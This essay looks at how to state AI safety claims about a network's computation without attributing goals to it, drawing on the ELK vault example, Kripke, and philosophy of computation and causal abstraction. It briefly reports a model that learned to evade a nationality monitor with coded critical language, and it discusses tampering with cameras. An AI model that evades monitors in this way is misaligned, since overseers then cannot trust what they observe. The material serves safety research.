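# Safety claims about a neural network's computation that do not attribute goals to it

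## Why state safety without saying what a network wants

A mechanism-level claim about a neural network is a safety claim about which computations the network performs, or can perform, made without saying what the network wants. An example is "No part of this system compares plans by their results a month ahead." Much of the discussion of AI safety is instead about goals, intentions and honesty, because people predict one another by working out what others want, and they do the same with machines. A trained network may fit several goals equally well, in its behaviour and perhaps in its internals too. A sentence such as "this system wants to help its users" might then be neither definitely true nor definitely false, and a safety argument that relied on it would fail however carefully engineers had tested the network. Mechanism-level claims are an attempt to avoid relying on such sentences.

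### How a network computes

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) explain how a neural network works through an invented system called SmartCredit, which assigns credit scores to mortgage applicants. SmartCredit is made of neurons, small programs that each take in a list of numbers, apply a mathematical function and pass on the result. The neurons are arranged in layers, and every connection from one layer to the next has a weight, a number that sets how much one neuron's output counts in the next neuron's input. With ten layers of 128 neurons, SmartCredit has about 150,000 connections. A forward pass is one run through the layers from input to output, and the network's activations are the numbers its neurons output during that run. The activations change from one applicant to the next, while the weights stay the same.

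An algorithm sets the network's weights during training. Engineers feed the network examples and score each output for error, and the algorithm makes small changes to the weights that would have lowered the error. SmartCredit's examples are millions of old cases, each with a human assessor's score. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained in broadly the same way. Each forward pass of a language model yields probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word); software then adds a token to the text and runs the network again. Many of these models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text, whereas the activations behind each token are long lists of numbers.

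In Cappelen and Dever's story, a bank's neural network gives an applicant named Lucie a credit score of 550. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank answers that it means nothing by itself. But the bank can say that the 550 is a credit score, because it decides what to use the output for. "Credit score" is an input-output label, a statement in words of what an input, output or action is. An answer to Lucie would be an internal label, a statement in words of what a state inside the network stands for, which is called the state's content. Cappelen and Dever go on to propose a way of attributing content to such systems, but they need a philosophical theory to do it because a network's weights come without labels.

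### Two goals that agree on every training case

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that protects a diamond in a vault by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. The owners watch through cameras and cannot follow most of what the AI does. Suppose engineers train a network for this job, and in every training case the cameras show a diamond exactly when the diamond is there. The goals "keep the diamond safe" and "keep the cameras showing a diamond" then lead to the same actions and the same score in every case. The training examples therefore don't favour either goal, though something else about training, such as a bias towards simpler solutions, might. The two goals lead to different actions only when somebody can swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with a camera.

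Christiano and colleagues raised the problem about a network's answers to questions rather than its goals. They wanted a network to report whether a diamond shown in video footage was really there. Training could produce either a component that reports what the system has worked out or one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Both fit the training data perfectly, and they could not say which one training would produce.

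Engineers might not know which goal a network has. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly what each does to the patients in its training environment. Its owners now want to use it on people who take a second drug that holds blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models of the disease produce identical statistics in training. With blood pressure fixed, the two treatments have average outcomes of 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, but 0.8 and 0.4 under the other, so the best choice flips. The paper assumes that one definite model guides the AI, but the AI's past behaviour does not reveal which one.

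An older example from philosophy raises the possibility that there is no fact about what a person means. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), imagines a person who has only ever added numbers below 57, and a sceptic who suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits both meanings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic grants the person perfect access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour, and argues that if they still can't cite a fact that singles out addition, no such fact exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* therefore classes the problem as metaphysical, not epistemological, though some philosophers disagree.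 Kripke himself found it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything, and there is a vast literature on how to avoid that conclusion.

Barman, Naim and Asher apply the argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), treating the training data as the past sums. They report that accuracy collapses on longer numbers, even in models that add almost perfectly at the lengths they trained on. This is good evidence that success in training does not establish which rule a model has learned, but not that there is no fact about which rule it learned, since testing on longer numbers was enough to show that the rule differed from addition.

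The vault network could be in either condition. With its weights fixed, it gives a definite output (or definite probabilities) on every possible input, including those where a thief brings a fake. If engineers could run enough of these cases and the outputs always favoured the stone over the picture, most people would say that they had discovered the goal. But suppose the network ignores a swap that leaves the picture unchanged, yet sounds the alarm when someone hangs a perfect photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The goal could be the picture, in which case the alarm is a mistake, or it could be the diamond, in which case the network has a blind spot for swaps. Even a complete list of outputs and weights might not rule out either reading. The goal would then have indeterminate content, which means that all the facts about the system leave two or more readings open. Nobody has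 shown that real networks are like this, but a safety argument about goals has to exclude the possibility.

Research on deception already faces this difficulty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers need clear examples of honest and deceptive behaviour to evaluate a detector. They say that labelling those examples requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which are hard to establish at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst. One of their cases is a model that summarises loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This might be planned concealment or a reflex with no plan behind it. Smith and colleagues expect a reflex because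 the training was so narrow, but say that it would take further investigation to tell.

### Whether a goal depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no investigation could objectively determine whether a system is goal-directed. One definition they criticise treats a system as goal-directed to the extent that its choices can be predicted by assuming it maximises some quantity. If every path in a maze ends in the same black hole, any choice a mouse makes is optimal, even random wandering, so whether the mouse counts as seeking black holes depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. They find a similar problem in choosing how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and each added condition gives another candidate goal that fits the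 same runs. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness reveals a relation between a system and a modelling framework, not an underlying property of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard do not think that examining a network's internals helps to identify its goals, because different internal states can realise the same goal and part of what fixes a goal may lie in the environment. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and tested whether another classifier could tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because a network that sorts points into two groups has no goal in any interesting sense, the test ignored activations, and, as they acknowledge, the second classifier may be at fault. The point about detail is harder to answer, because someone with a better instrument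 would still have to decide how finely to distinguish goals.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite this argument and conclude from it that behaviour is not enough, but they do examine the model's activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move through text mazes one step at a time. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to reconstruct what was in each cell of the maze. The best reconstructions got about 75 percent of cells right and placed the agent and the goal square, though blurred, close to their true positions. Averaged over maze sizes, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, as were 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. This suggests that such mistakes came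 from a poor map rather than weak pursuit of the goal, which behaviour alone could not show.

It is still unclear whether the decoded map drives the model's moves. The real maze predicted the moves somewhat better than the reconstruction did, and the model's choices did not change when the researchers altered activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked. The researchers also take the goal as given, since they prompt the model to reach the goal square and define a correct move as one that leads there. In another test, they placed a useless key on one of two equally short routes, and the model picked it up in 67.3 percent of runs. This could reflect a minor goal of collecting keys or, as Arghal and colleagues suspect, a leftover association between keys and progress in games, and the probes do not settle which. The probe results can be stated without attributing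 a goal to the model. A classifier can recover a rough map from certain activations, and most moves agree with that map.

### The form of a claim about mechanism

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the diamond report, gives a reason to expect that such descriptions are available. Training affects what a network does only through the weights it produces, so it should be possible to explain any behaviour from the weights and the inputs. The Alignment Research Center admitted that it had no adequate definition of "explanation", and much of the difficulty of making mechanism-level claims comes from lacking one.

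In general form, a claim of this kind runs: network N, on inputs D, performs no computation of kind K, under an allowed way of describing N, up to a stated error. Write T for the set of allowed descriptions and ε for the error. For x drawn from D, the claim is then

Pr[under some description in T, N performs a computation of kind K on x] ≤ ε.

Suppose the vault's owners want to rule out a network that picks its commands by checking how the footage will look. They have to specify each part of the safety claim.

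N has to include everything that chooses the commands. In Christiano and colleagues' design, a learned predictor forecasts the footage, and a separate search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor and executes the best. A claim about the predictor alone could be true without covering the search. So let N be a single network, with its weights as of a given date, that turns sensor readings directly into commands.

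D cannot be the training cases, because the two goals agree on them. It might be a year of ordinary readings and readings from staged burglaries. If D is a probability distribution, ε limits how often K occurs under that distribution. This limit gives little assurance against a thief who chooses the inputs.

K needs a checkable definition. Here it could be a computation in which the network has an internal state for each of several possible commands, derives a number from each state, and outputs the command with the highest number. Each state would have to match the camera footage that its command would lead to.

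T determines what counts as finding such states. The owners might accept only states that a linear function can recover from the activations of one layer, and only if altering them changes the command accordingly. On mazes of 11 by 11 cells, Arghal and colleagues' linear probes reached 39.1 percent accuracy, while a small non-linear probe reached 75.7 percent, so a researcher who allowed only linear probes would have found little trace of a map. A narrow T makes a denial of K easy to satisfy, even if the network has K in a form that nobody looked for. But if T is very permissive, an analyst may have enough freedom of description to read K into almost any large network.

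The error has to cover both the share of inputs on which K may occur and how closely a state must match the footage to count. The completed claim might be that, under linear descriptions of single layers, on at most one reading in 100,000 the network chooses a command by comparing states that match future footage to within a set tolerance.

Researchers have developed several kinds of safety claim that do not attribute goals to a network. One is that the network does no internal search over distant outcomes. Internal search is computation that generates options, predicts their results, scores the results and selects an option by its score. Another kind limits opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation with no human-readable intermediate step. Researchers also try to estimate from the weights how often a network would produce a specified bad output, even when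 testing would be unlikely to find one. A claim that there is no mechanistic anomaly means that an output came from the same mechanism as similar outputs on a trusted set, the examples on which people take the system's behaviour to be acceptable and to arise in the normal way. In the standard example of an anomaly, a diamond appears on camera because of a fake. Other claims are that a network does not represent some subject, such as the position of the cameras. Noninterference is the property that changing one class of inputs never changes a given class of outputs. For example, nothing written on a visitor's badge could affect the locks.

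None of this guarantees that talk of content has gone. Internal labels can reintroduce it. Calling a state inside the vault network "predicted footage" means saying what the state is about, and philosophers and engineers can dispute whether a statistical match with later footage would serve the same purpose on its own. Input-output labels can also introduce content. "Camera reading" and "lock command" are fairly unproblematic because engineers know which wire goes where, but applying "untrusted text" or "sends an email" may take judgement.

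Content can also enter through the linking premise, the assumption that connects a fact about mechanism to a conclusion about safety. For the vault, the premise might be that a network that never compares predicted footage will not tamper with the cameras. That could be false. Training might have left a reflex that turns a camera to the wall whenever a certain pattern of light appears. The reflex would not compare anything, so the completed claim would still be true of that network. The owners would have to argue for the premise separately and say what they count as tampering.

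## Can a computation be identified without saying what its states mean?

Anyone who claims that a network performs no computation of kind K needs to know what would count as performing one. Philosophers of mind treat this as part of the problem of individuating computations, which is to explain what makes two systems, or one system described twice, perform the same computation. They have debated the problem for more than forty years, mostly with brains in mind, and disagree about whether the answer depends on what a system's states are about. If it does, mechanism-level claims also depend on what the states are about, and any indeterminacy in what they are about carries over to the claims.

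Jerry Fodor, one of the philosophers who made the computational theory of mind prominent, held that there is no computation without representation, meaning that a process is computational only if it operates on states that stand for something. He also held that the process responds only to the form, or syntax, of those states, which is roughly the shapes and arrangement of the symbols. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, quotes a 1980 passage in which Fodor calls computational processes "both symbolic and formal", symbolic because of the first requirement and formal because of the second. For example, a pocket calculator's digits stand for numbers, but its circuits respond to voltages and would behave the same way if 0 stood for an apple and 1 for an orange.

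On this view, a computer's states must have content, but its syntactic structure alone determines which computation it performs. Two machines that manipulate symbols by the same rules therefore perform the same computation, whatever the symbols mean. Oron Shagrir agrees that circuits respond only to form, but he denies that syntactic structure alone determines the computation, because a system can have more than one such structure at once.

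### A device that computes both AND and OR

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Shagrir describes a device, P, with two input channels and one output channel. Each channel carries a low voltage (L, 0–3 volts), a medium one (M, 4–6 volts) or a high one (H, 7–10 volts). P emits H if both inputs are H, L if both are L, and M otherwise. To treat P as a logic gate, somebody has to say which voltages count as 0 and which as 1.

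| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Only H counts as 1 | M and H count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | H | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H | M | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| H | L | M | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| M | H | M | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M | M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| M | L | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| L | H | M | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| L | M | M | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| L | L | L | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

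The same device, P, is an AND gate if only H counts as 1 and an OR gate if both M and H count as 1.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had made a much stronger claim, that almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. Critics replied that such results depend on arbitrary mappings that group unrelated physical states together. That objection does not apply to P, because both readings group neighbouring voltages together, use the same coding for inputs and outputs, and follow the way the device works. Shagrir claims only that some systems implement more than one computation. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, go further and conclude that, except in special cases, a system's physical dynamics do not determine which function it computes.

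The function a larger circuit computes can also depend on which states count as 1. Shagrir's second device, Q, is an XOR gate (1 when exactly one input is 1) if only H counts as 1, and an OR gate if M and H both do. If P and Q receive the same two inputs and only H counts as 1, together they add two binary digits. For example, two H inputs give the outputs 1 and 0, which is binary for two. If M also counts as 1, the same circuit is two OR gates, and the same run gives 1 and 1. Another device, R, computes AND under both codings, but some of its runs have different values under each. When R receives two M inputs and outputs M, the run is two 0s giving 0 if only H counts as 1, and two 1s giving 1 if M does too.

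Mark Sprevak reached a similar result with an ordinary gate that has only two voltage levels, as Dewhurst (2016) explains in *Individuation Without Representation*. The gate emits 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if 5 volts counts as 1, and an OR gate if 0 volts counts as 1. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, distinguish this problem from Shagrir's, because here the groups of voltages stay fixed and only their names change. They report that Gualtiero Piccinini, a leading opponent of the view that computation depends on content, replies that renaming states does not alter how a gate works. He regards the grouping of physical states as the real difficulty, and P is the standard example of it.

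### Content as the deciding factor

Shagrir argues that when people classify computing systems, they often count only one of the functions a system implements. Suppose two people add numbers with different devices, and only one device can also be read as a pair of OR gates. Shagrir thinks everyone would call the devices computationally equivalent as adders, because the extra structure plays no part in the adding. Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001) gives a biological version of the argument. Mary's and Paul's brains use the same procedure to work out depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. But one of Mary's neurons has three stable levels, so her visual system also implements a structure that Paul's does not. A science of vision that counted every implemented structure would put Mary and Paul in different classes, and might never find a generalisation that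 held for both.

The voltages inside P support both readings, so they cannot determine which structure counts as the computation. Shagrir concludes that content determines it. P computes AND if L and M stand for zero and H stands for one, and OR if L stands for zero and both M and H stand for one. Only sameness and difference of content matter here, so replacing zero and one with green and red leaves the computation the same, as the calculator example suggests it should. Changing what M stands for so that it matches H rather than L does alter the computation. A theorist therefore needs to know which states stand for the same thing. That is less than knowing what each state stands for, but it might be just as hard to establish.

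Sprevak also concludes that computation requires content. Shagrir cites Christopher Peacocke among philosophers associated with the stronger claim that computational processes are sensitive to what their states mean. Shagrir's own argument does not need this claim, because a theorist can classify processes by content even if the content has no effect on the voltages, just as a librarian can sort books by owner although ownership doesn't affect the paper.

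The argument works by elimination, so it is weaker if some other factor could determine which computation a system performs. Shagrir allows that facts about the system's wider surroundings might always do this, but says that nobody has shown it. He also admits that the argument does not deal directly with systems whose states have no content. The semantic view could also make claims about a trained network's computation as indeterminate as claims about its goals. For example, if all the facts left open whether M stands for the same thing as H, nothing would settle whether the device computes AND or OR.

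### Function instead of content

Piccinini accepts that P implements both functions and that something outside P selects between them, but he thinks P's role in a larger mechanism is enough to select one. Suppose P controls a robotic arm that moves when the output is H and stays still when it is L or M. L and M then count as the same output because they have the same effect on the arm, so P computes AND. Piccinini thinks that in an animal, this kind of analysis need not extend beyond sensory receptors and muscle fibres.

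Shagrir replies that the arm can have the same problem as the voltages. A closer look might show that M produces a medium movement and H a large one. P then computes AND if "movement" means only the large one, and OR if it means both. Looking beyond the arm may not help, since large movements might reach apples and medium ones small apples. Piccinini has suggested that a system usually performs its "maximal task", the one that uses every input and output it can distinguish. On that view, P would be a three-valued gate. Fresco and colleagues doubt this in their 2024 paper. Engineers typically build a processor's arithmetic unit with more inputs than any single job requires, and evolution does not guarantee efficient design either.

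Function and content can also pick out different computations. In another of Shagrir's cases, L stands for an apple and both M and H stand for an orange, but only H moves the arm. A scientist would describe the device as computing OR to explain how it sorts fruit, and as computing AND to explain when the arm moves. Shagrir reads Piccinini as agreeing that computational theories sometimes explain tasks like sorting fruit, and concludes that content must determine the computation in at least some cases. But the example is equally compatible with the device performing both computations, each of which explains something different.

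Fresco and colleagues try to avoid content by considering what a mechanism is ultimately for. They imagine plankton with two light receptors, each of which distinguishes no light, dim light and bright light. The animal drifts when neither receptor detects light, swims upwards when both detect bright light, and swims sideways otherwise. This is the same table as P's. If the system evolved because swimming up in bright light led to food near the surface, only bright light counts as 1 and the system computes AND. If it evolved because moving in any light took the animal away from competitors, dim light counts too and the system computes OR. If both benefits played a part, the system has both functions and performs different computations in different contexts. Fresco and colleagues propose looking first inside the system, then at its immediate surroundings, and only then at distant effects, stopping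 as soon as one of these settles the computation.

This could be content under another name, because the most popular scientific theories of representation also appeal to evolved functions. Fresco and colleagues answer that hearts and wings have functions without representing anything, and that most of those theories require something more for representation, such as a sender and a receiver. That seems right, but their view has another drawback, which they accept. Suppose some of the plankton move to a part of the world where the rest of the animal no longer uses the system's output. On their view, the system then stops computing, although nothing inside it has changed. Two physically identical animals can also differ in what they compute because their histories differ. If the same holds for neural networks, nobody could tell what a network computes from its weights alone, and anyone applying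 the view to networks would have to argue that training is enough like natural selection to give their parts functions.

### Physical structure alone

Dewhurst thinks a gate's computation can be identified without choosing between AND and OR. He agrees that a gate's logical function is open until someone assigns or identifies its content, but he distinguishes that function from the gate's computation. On his view, a list of the voltages P emits for each pair of inputs fully describes its computation. Take Sprevak's gate and its mirror image, which emits 0 volts only when both inputs are 0 volts. Nobody can tell from the voltages which of them is the AND gate, but anyone can tell the two apart when they are in the same system, and Dewhurst thinks that is enough to individuate them.

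A drawback of this view is that devices that seem equivalent turn out not to be. An adder with two voltage levels and an adder with three have different physical structures, so they perform different computations. No two devices match in every physical detail, and Dewhurst acknowledges that his argument might imply that no two systems are ever computationally equivalent. He calls this a serious issue and is unsure how best to respond. One option is to let experts decide which physical properties matter, as they do when they compare one person's heart and blood vessels with another's. Shagrir replies that the experts need a set of computational properties to choose from. If the full physical structure is the only one, the two adders still perform different computations. If "computes AND" is also in the set, then a system's computation can be something less than its full structure, as Shagrir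 claims.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo's version, which Shagrir discusses, is less strict. It replaces the voltages with arbitrary letters and keeps only the pattern: A with A gives A, C with C gives C, and everything else gives B. A hydraulic device with three water pressures could perform the same computation as P. Coelho Mollo still counts a two-level gate and a three-level gate as different, and he thinks this is correct because the three-level gate can do more.

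Shagrir objects that scientists do not classify computations so finely. Neuroscientists explain how the brain keeps track of eye position by saying that a group of neurons integrates eye velocity over time, and the explanation holds whether or not the neurons could also make finer distinctions. On Coelho Mollo's view, however, P would be a different kind of computer if it turned out to treat 0–1 volts differently from 1.5–3 volts. This is a particular problem for neural networks because their activations can take a great many values. Slight retraining could change which distinctions a network makes and so, on this view, change its computation, even if no user would notice.

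### Mathematics first, everyday content as a gloss

Frances Egan thinks a theory of computation should mention mathematical content and leave out everyday content. Shagrir explains in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that Egan's account uses two mappings. A realisation function groups physical states into vehicles, the states that carry content. An interpretation function then maps the inputs and outputs of those vehicles to mathematical values. For example, the theory of the neurons that track eye position describes them as computing an integral. It does not include the claim that the input stands for the eye's velocity and the output for its position. Egan calls this kind of content an "explanatory gloss", something like a commonsense model, which connects the theory to the questions people wanted it to answer.

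Egan holds that computational vehicles, the structures that carry content, are as real as written texts or maps. If she is right, someone would not need to mention what a network's states mean in everyday terms to deny that it computes a given function. Her view is therefore a natural starting point for defending safety claims that do not label the network's internal states.

Shagrir objects that choosing the mathematical function may require everyday content. He imagines a gate that emits a high voltage if either input is high, connected to pressure sensors on the two sides of a robot's grasping surface. In one robot, high voltages stand for pressure, so a high output signals pressure on at least one side, and OR explains when the arm moves. In another robot, low voltages stand for pressure. The output is low only when both inputs are low, so a low output signals pressure on both sides,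 and AND explains when the arm moves. Egan dismisses deviant interpretations because they explain nothing, but each of these interpretations explains one robot's behavior. If the choice between OR and AND depends on what the voltages stand for, and what they stand for is only a gloss, then the choice of mathematical function is partly a gloss too.

In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies challenge the other half of Egan's position. They argue that neuroscientists cannot find the vehicles without first assigning content, since they look for activity that correlates with whatever they think the brain is representing. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that the search needs an experimental variable, such as a feature of a stimulus or an aspect of behaviour. But a correlation is not enough to establish content, and a scientist can record one without deciding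 what the signal stands for.

Michael Kirchhoff argues in his *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* that realism about the vehicles is also mistaken, because computational models are idealised and leave out things like random noise. He accepts that such a model may be approximately true, and that is enough for a safety claim with a stated error.

### Content, surroundings and observers

Piccinini, and Fresco and colleagues, look outside a system to identify its computation, but they appeal to functions rather than content. An account can also require content without requiring anything outside the system. Shagrir's 2001 argument does not assume that the content of a mental state depends on the environment, and Egan's mathematical content is about numbers rather than the environment.

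The opposing view, that a system's computation depends only on its physical structure, is called individualism. *Miscomputing Individualistically*, an essay defending individualism, describes rejecting it as the dominant position. Individualism implies that an exact copy of a network performs the same computations wherever it is installed. This would matter to engineers because, if individualism is false, a claim that was true of the network in one product might be false of the copy in another.

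Whether computation depends on an observer's interests is a separate question. Shagrir says it does not, though he thinks computation is relative to a task. Scientists choose whether to study how Mary's visual system computes depth, but the system does so either way, and they cannot choose which structure performs the task. Curtis-Trudel argues in *The Determinacy of Computation* (2022) that a system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed scheme for labelling its states. Once the scheme is specified, anyone can check the result, though different people may prefer different schemes. Dewhurst expects some arbitrariness in deciding which physical properties are relevant, but no more than in other sciences.

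Shagrir's answer is more convincing for eyes than for artificial systems. In his 2001 paper, he treats an artificial system's content as derivative, meaning it comes from how people interpret the system's states. Engineers interpret a neural network's inputs and outputs, but usually not the states in between. If content needed an interpreter, most of a network's internal states would have no content until somebody studied them.

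### Denying that a device computes F

Suppose P is the fruit sorter, where L stands for an apple, M and H each stand for an orange, and the arm moves only on H. An engineer says, "This device does not compute AND."

On Shagrir's view, the statement is true if we are asking how the device sorts fruit, because M and H have the same content and the device therefore computes OR. If its users decided that M should stand for an apple, the statement would become false without any change to the wiring. Piccinini would call it false in both cases, since the arm treats L and M alike. Fresco and colleagues could agree with him here, but if the arm also had a medium movement, they might need to know what the movements were for. On Egan's view, the answer depends on which mappings belong to the theory. Once someone has specified the mappings, the answer follows mathematically, and the remaining difficulty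 is justifying the choice.

For Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo, the statement is about logic, not computation. A computational claim would deny that the device has a certain pattern of voltages, or of As, Bs and Cs. Such a denial can be precise and still exclude very little. If an engineer proves that no part of a system has P's pattern, the system might still contain an ordinary two-level AND gate, because that gate's pattern is different.

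An engineer can avoid much of this dispute by claiming that a device does not implement a function F under any allowed description. Content, function and the rest are used to choose one of the computations that a device implements, and this claim doesn't require that choice. Shagrir himself holds that implementation does not involve content, and the critics he answers accept that P implements more than one function.

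Suppose the rules require the same coding for P's inputs and outputs, and require it to work for all nine pairs of inputs. There are only three ways to divide L, M and H into two groups, so every case can be checked. Putting L with H fails, because two L inputs give L while L with H gives M, so the same pair of digits would have two different outputs. Each of the other divisions gives AND or OR, depending on which group counts as 1. Under these rules, P does not compute XOR whatever the voltages stand for, but it does compute AND under some codings.

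A change in the rules can reverse the first result. Suppose P receives only L and H as inputs, coded as 0 and 1, and its outputs are coded separately, with M as 1 and both L and H as 0. P now gives 1 exactly when its inputs differ, which is XOR. A component that responded only to medium voltages could use this XOR output, so to rule out this coding, an engineer would have to show that the system contains no such component. Researchers face the same choice of rules on a much larger scale when they match a trained network to an algorithm.

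## Matching a trained network to an algorithm

Philosophers call Putnam's and Searle's claims triviality arguments. If almost everything implements almost every computation, saying that a network implements a particular one means very little. These arguments treat a computation as a single sequence of states. For example, someone could list the states that a wall passes through in a minute and match them, in order, with the states of a running word processor. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes David Chalmers's reply, which requires more structure. On his account, a computational state has several components, a separate part of the physical system must realise each one, and those parts must affect one another as the components do. The match must also hold for what would have happened if a part had been in a different state.

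Researchers can check whether a neural network implements a particular algorithm, because they can record every activation and change any of them. Nobody can do this for a brain in any detail.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues make Chalmers's idea precise with causal abstraction, a match between a network and a simpler algorithm under which interventions on one have the corresponding effects in the other. They treat the network L and the algorithm H as sets of variables, each of which gets its value from earlier variables. An intervention overrides this, for example by holding a neuron at 3 whatever its inputs are. One translation, τ, turns a state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables. Another, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

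τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. For the network to match the algorithm, both procedures have to give the same values.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation does not specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Researchers therefore usually require each variable to have its own group of neurons. The groups can't overlap, but some neurons may belong to none of them.

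Most tests use interchange interventions. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations that correspond to some variable in the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, and overwrites the same activations with the recorded ones. The researcher also runs the algorithm on the base input, but sets the variable to the value it had on the source input. If the network runs the algorithm, the two outputs should match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they do. A swap tests whether the network's output depends on the variable, while a probe can show only that the variable is recoverable from the activations.

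### Two inputs worked through

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four digits, each 0 or 1, and the task is to say whether the first two are related in the same way (equal or different) as the last two. The algorithm sets B1 to 1 if the first two digits are equal and B2 to 1 if the last two are equal, then outputs C = 1 if B1 equals B2. Each step is an XNOR gate, which gives 1 when its inputs match.

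The network has four inputs, x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output, Y. Every neuron takes a weighted sum of the layer before it and replaces a negative result with 0. The first hidden layer computes x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3. Its first two neurons therefore have equal values exactly when x1 = x2, and its last two exactly when x3 = x4. Let p be the sum of the first two neurons and q the sum of the last two. The second hidden layer computes p − q, q − p, p and q. Y is the sum of the first two minus 0.99 times each of the other two.

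The translation sets B1 to 1 if the first two neurons of the first hidden layer are equal, B2 to 1 if the last two are equal, and C to 1 if Y is 0. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer.

| | Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | Input (1, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output Y | 0.01 | 0 |
| Translated into B1, B2, C | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
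| Algorithm's own B1, B2, C | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

If the network added the terms it subtracts in the last step, the second input would give 1.98, which translates as C = 0, but the algorithm gives C = 1.

If we swap B1 with (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 1) as the source, then in the algorithm B1 changes from 1 to 0, B2 stays at 0, and C becomes 1. In the network, the first two neurons change from 0, 0 to 1, 0, and Y falls from 0.01 to 0, which also translates as C = 1. Each pair of neurons has only three possible states on inputs of this kind, and all nine combinations agree with the algorithm.

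### Translating before matching

Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of that network by hand, but training tends to spread information over many neurons, each of which contributes to several variables. When Geiger, Wu and others (2024) examined a network trained on hierarchical equality, they could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. They found a match after rotating a layer's activation space, which makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of neurons. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to adjust it until swaps in the new coordinates have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

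A rotation is a modest change, but the definition works with any class of reversible translations, so someone has to choose which translations to allow. These are called the admissible maps. Shagrir's voltage device involves a similar choice on a smaller scale, since it computes AND under one coding and OR under another.

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. One circuit compares the first pair of digits in a variable D1 and computes the final answer from all four digits in a variable D2. No variable compares the second pair alone. But the digits in that pair are equal exactly when D1 and D2 have the same value, so a map that recombines D1 and D2 matches this circuit to the original algorithm. Intervening is awkward, because to set the algorithm's variable B1, an experimenter has to fix D1 and also rewrite the function that computes D2. Geiger and colleagues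 acknowledge that many people would deny that such a circuit really runs the algorithm.

### If every map is admissible

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, a network matches every algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
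- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm fits into the network, so that its steps can go in order into the layers with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, each layer has a reversible map such that every interchange intervention on the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

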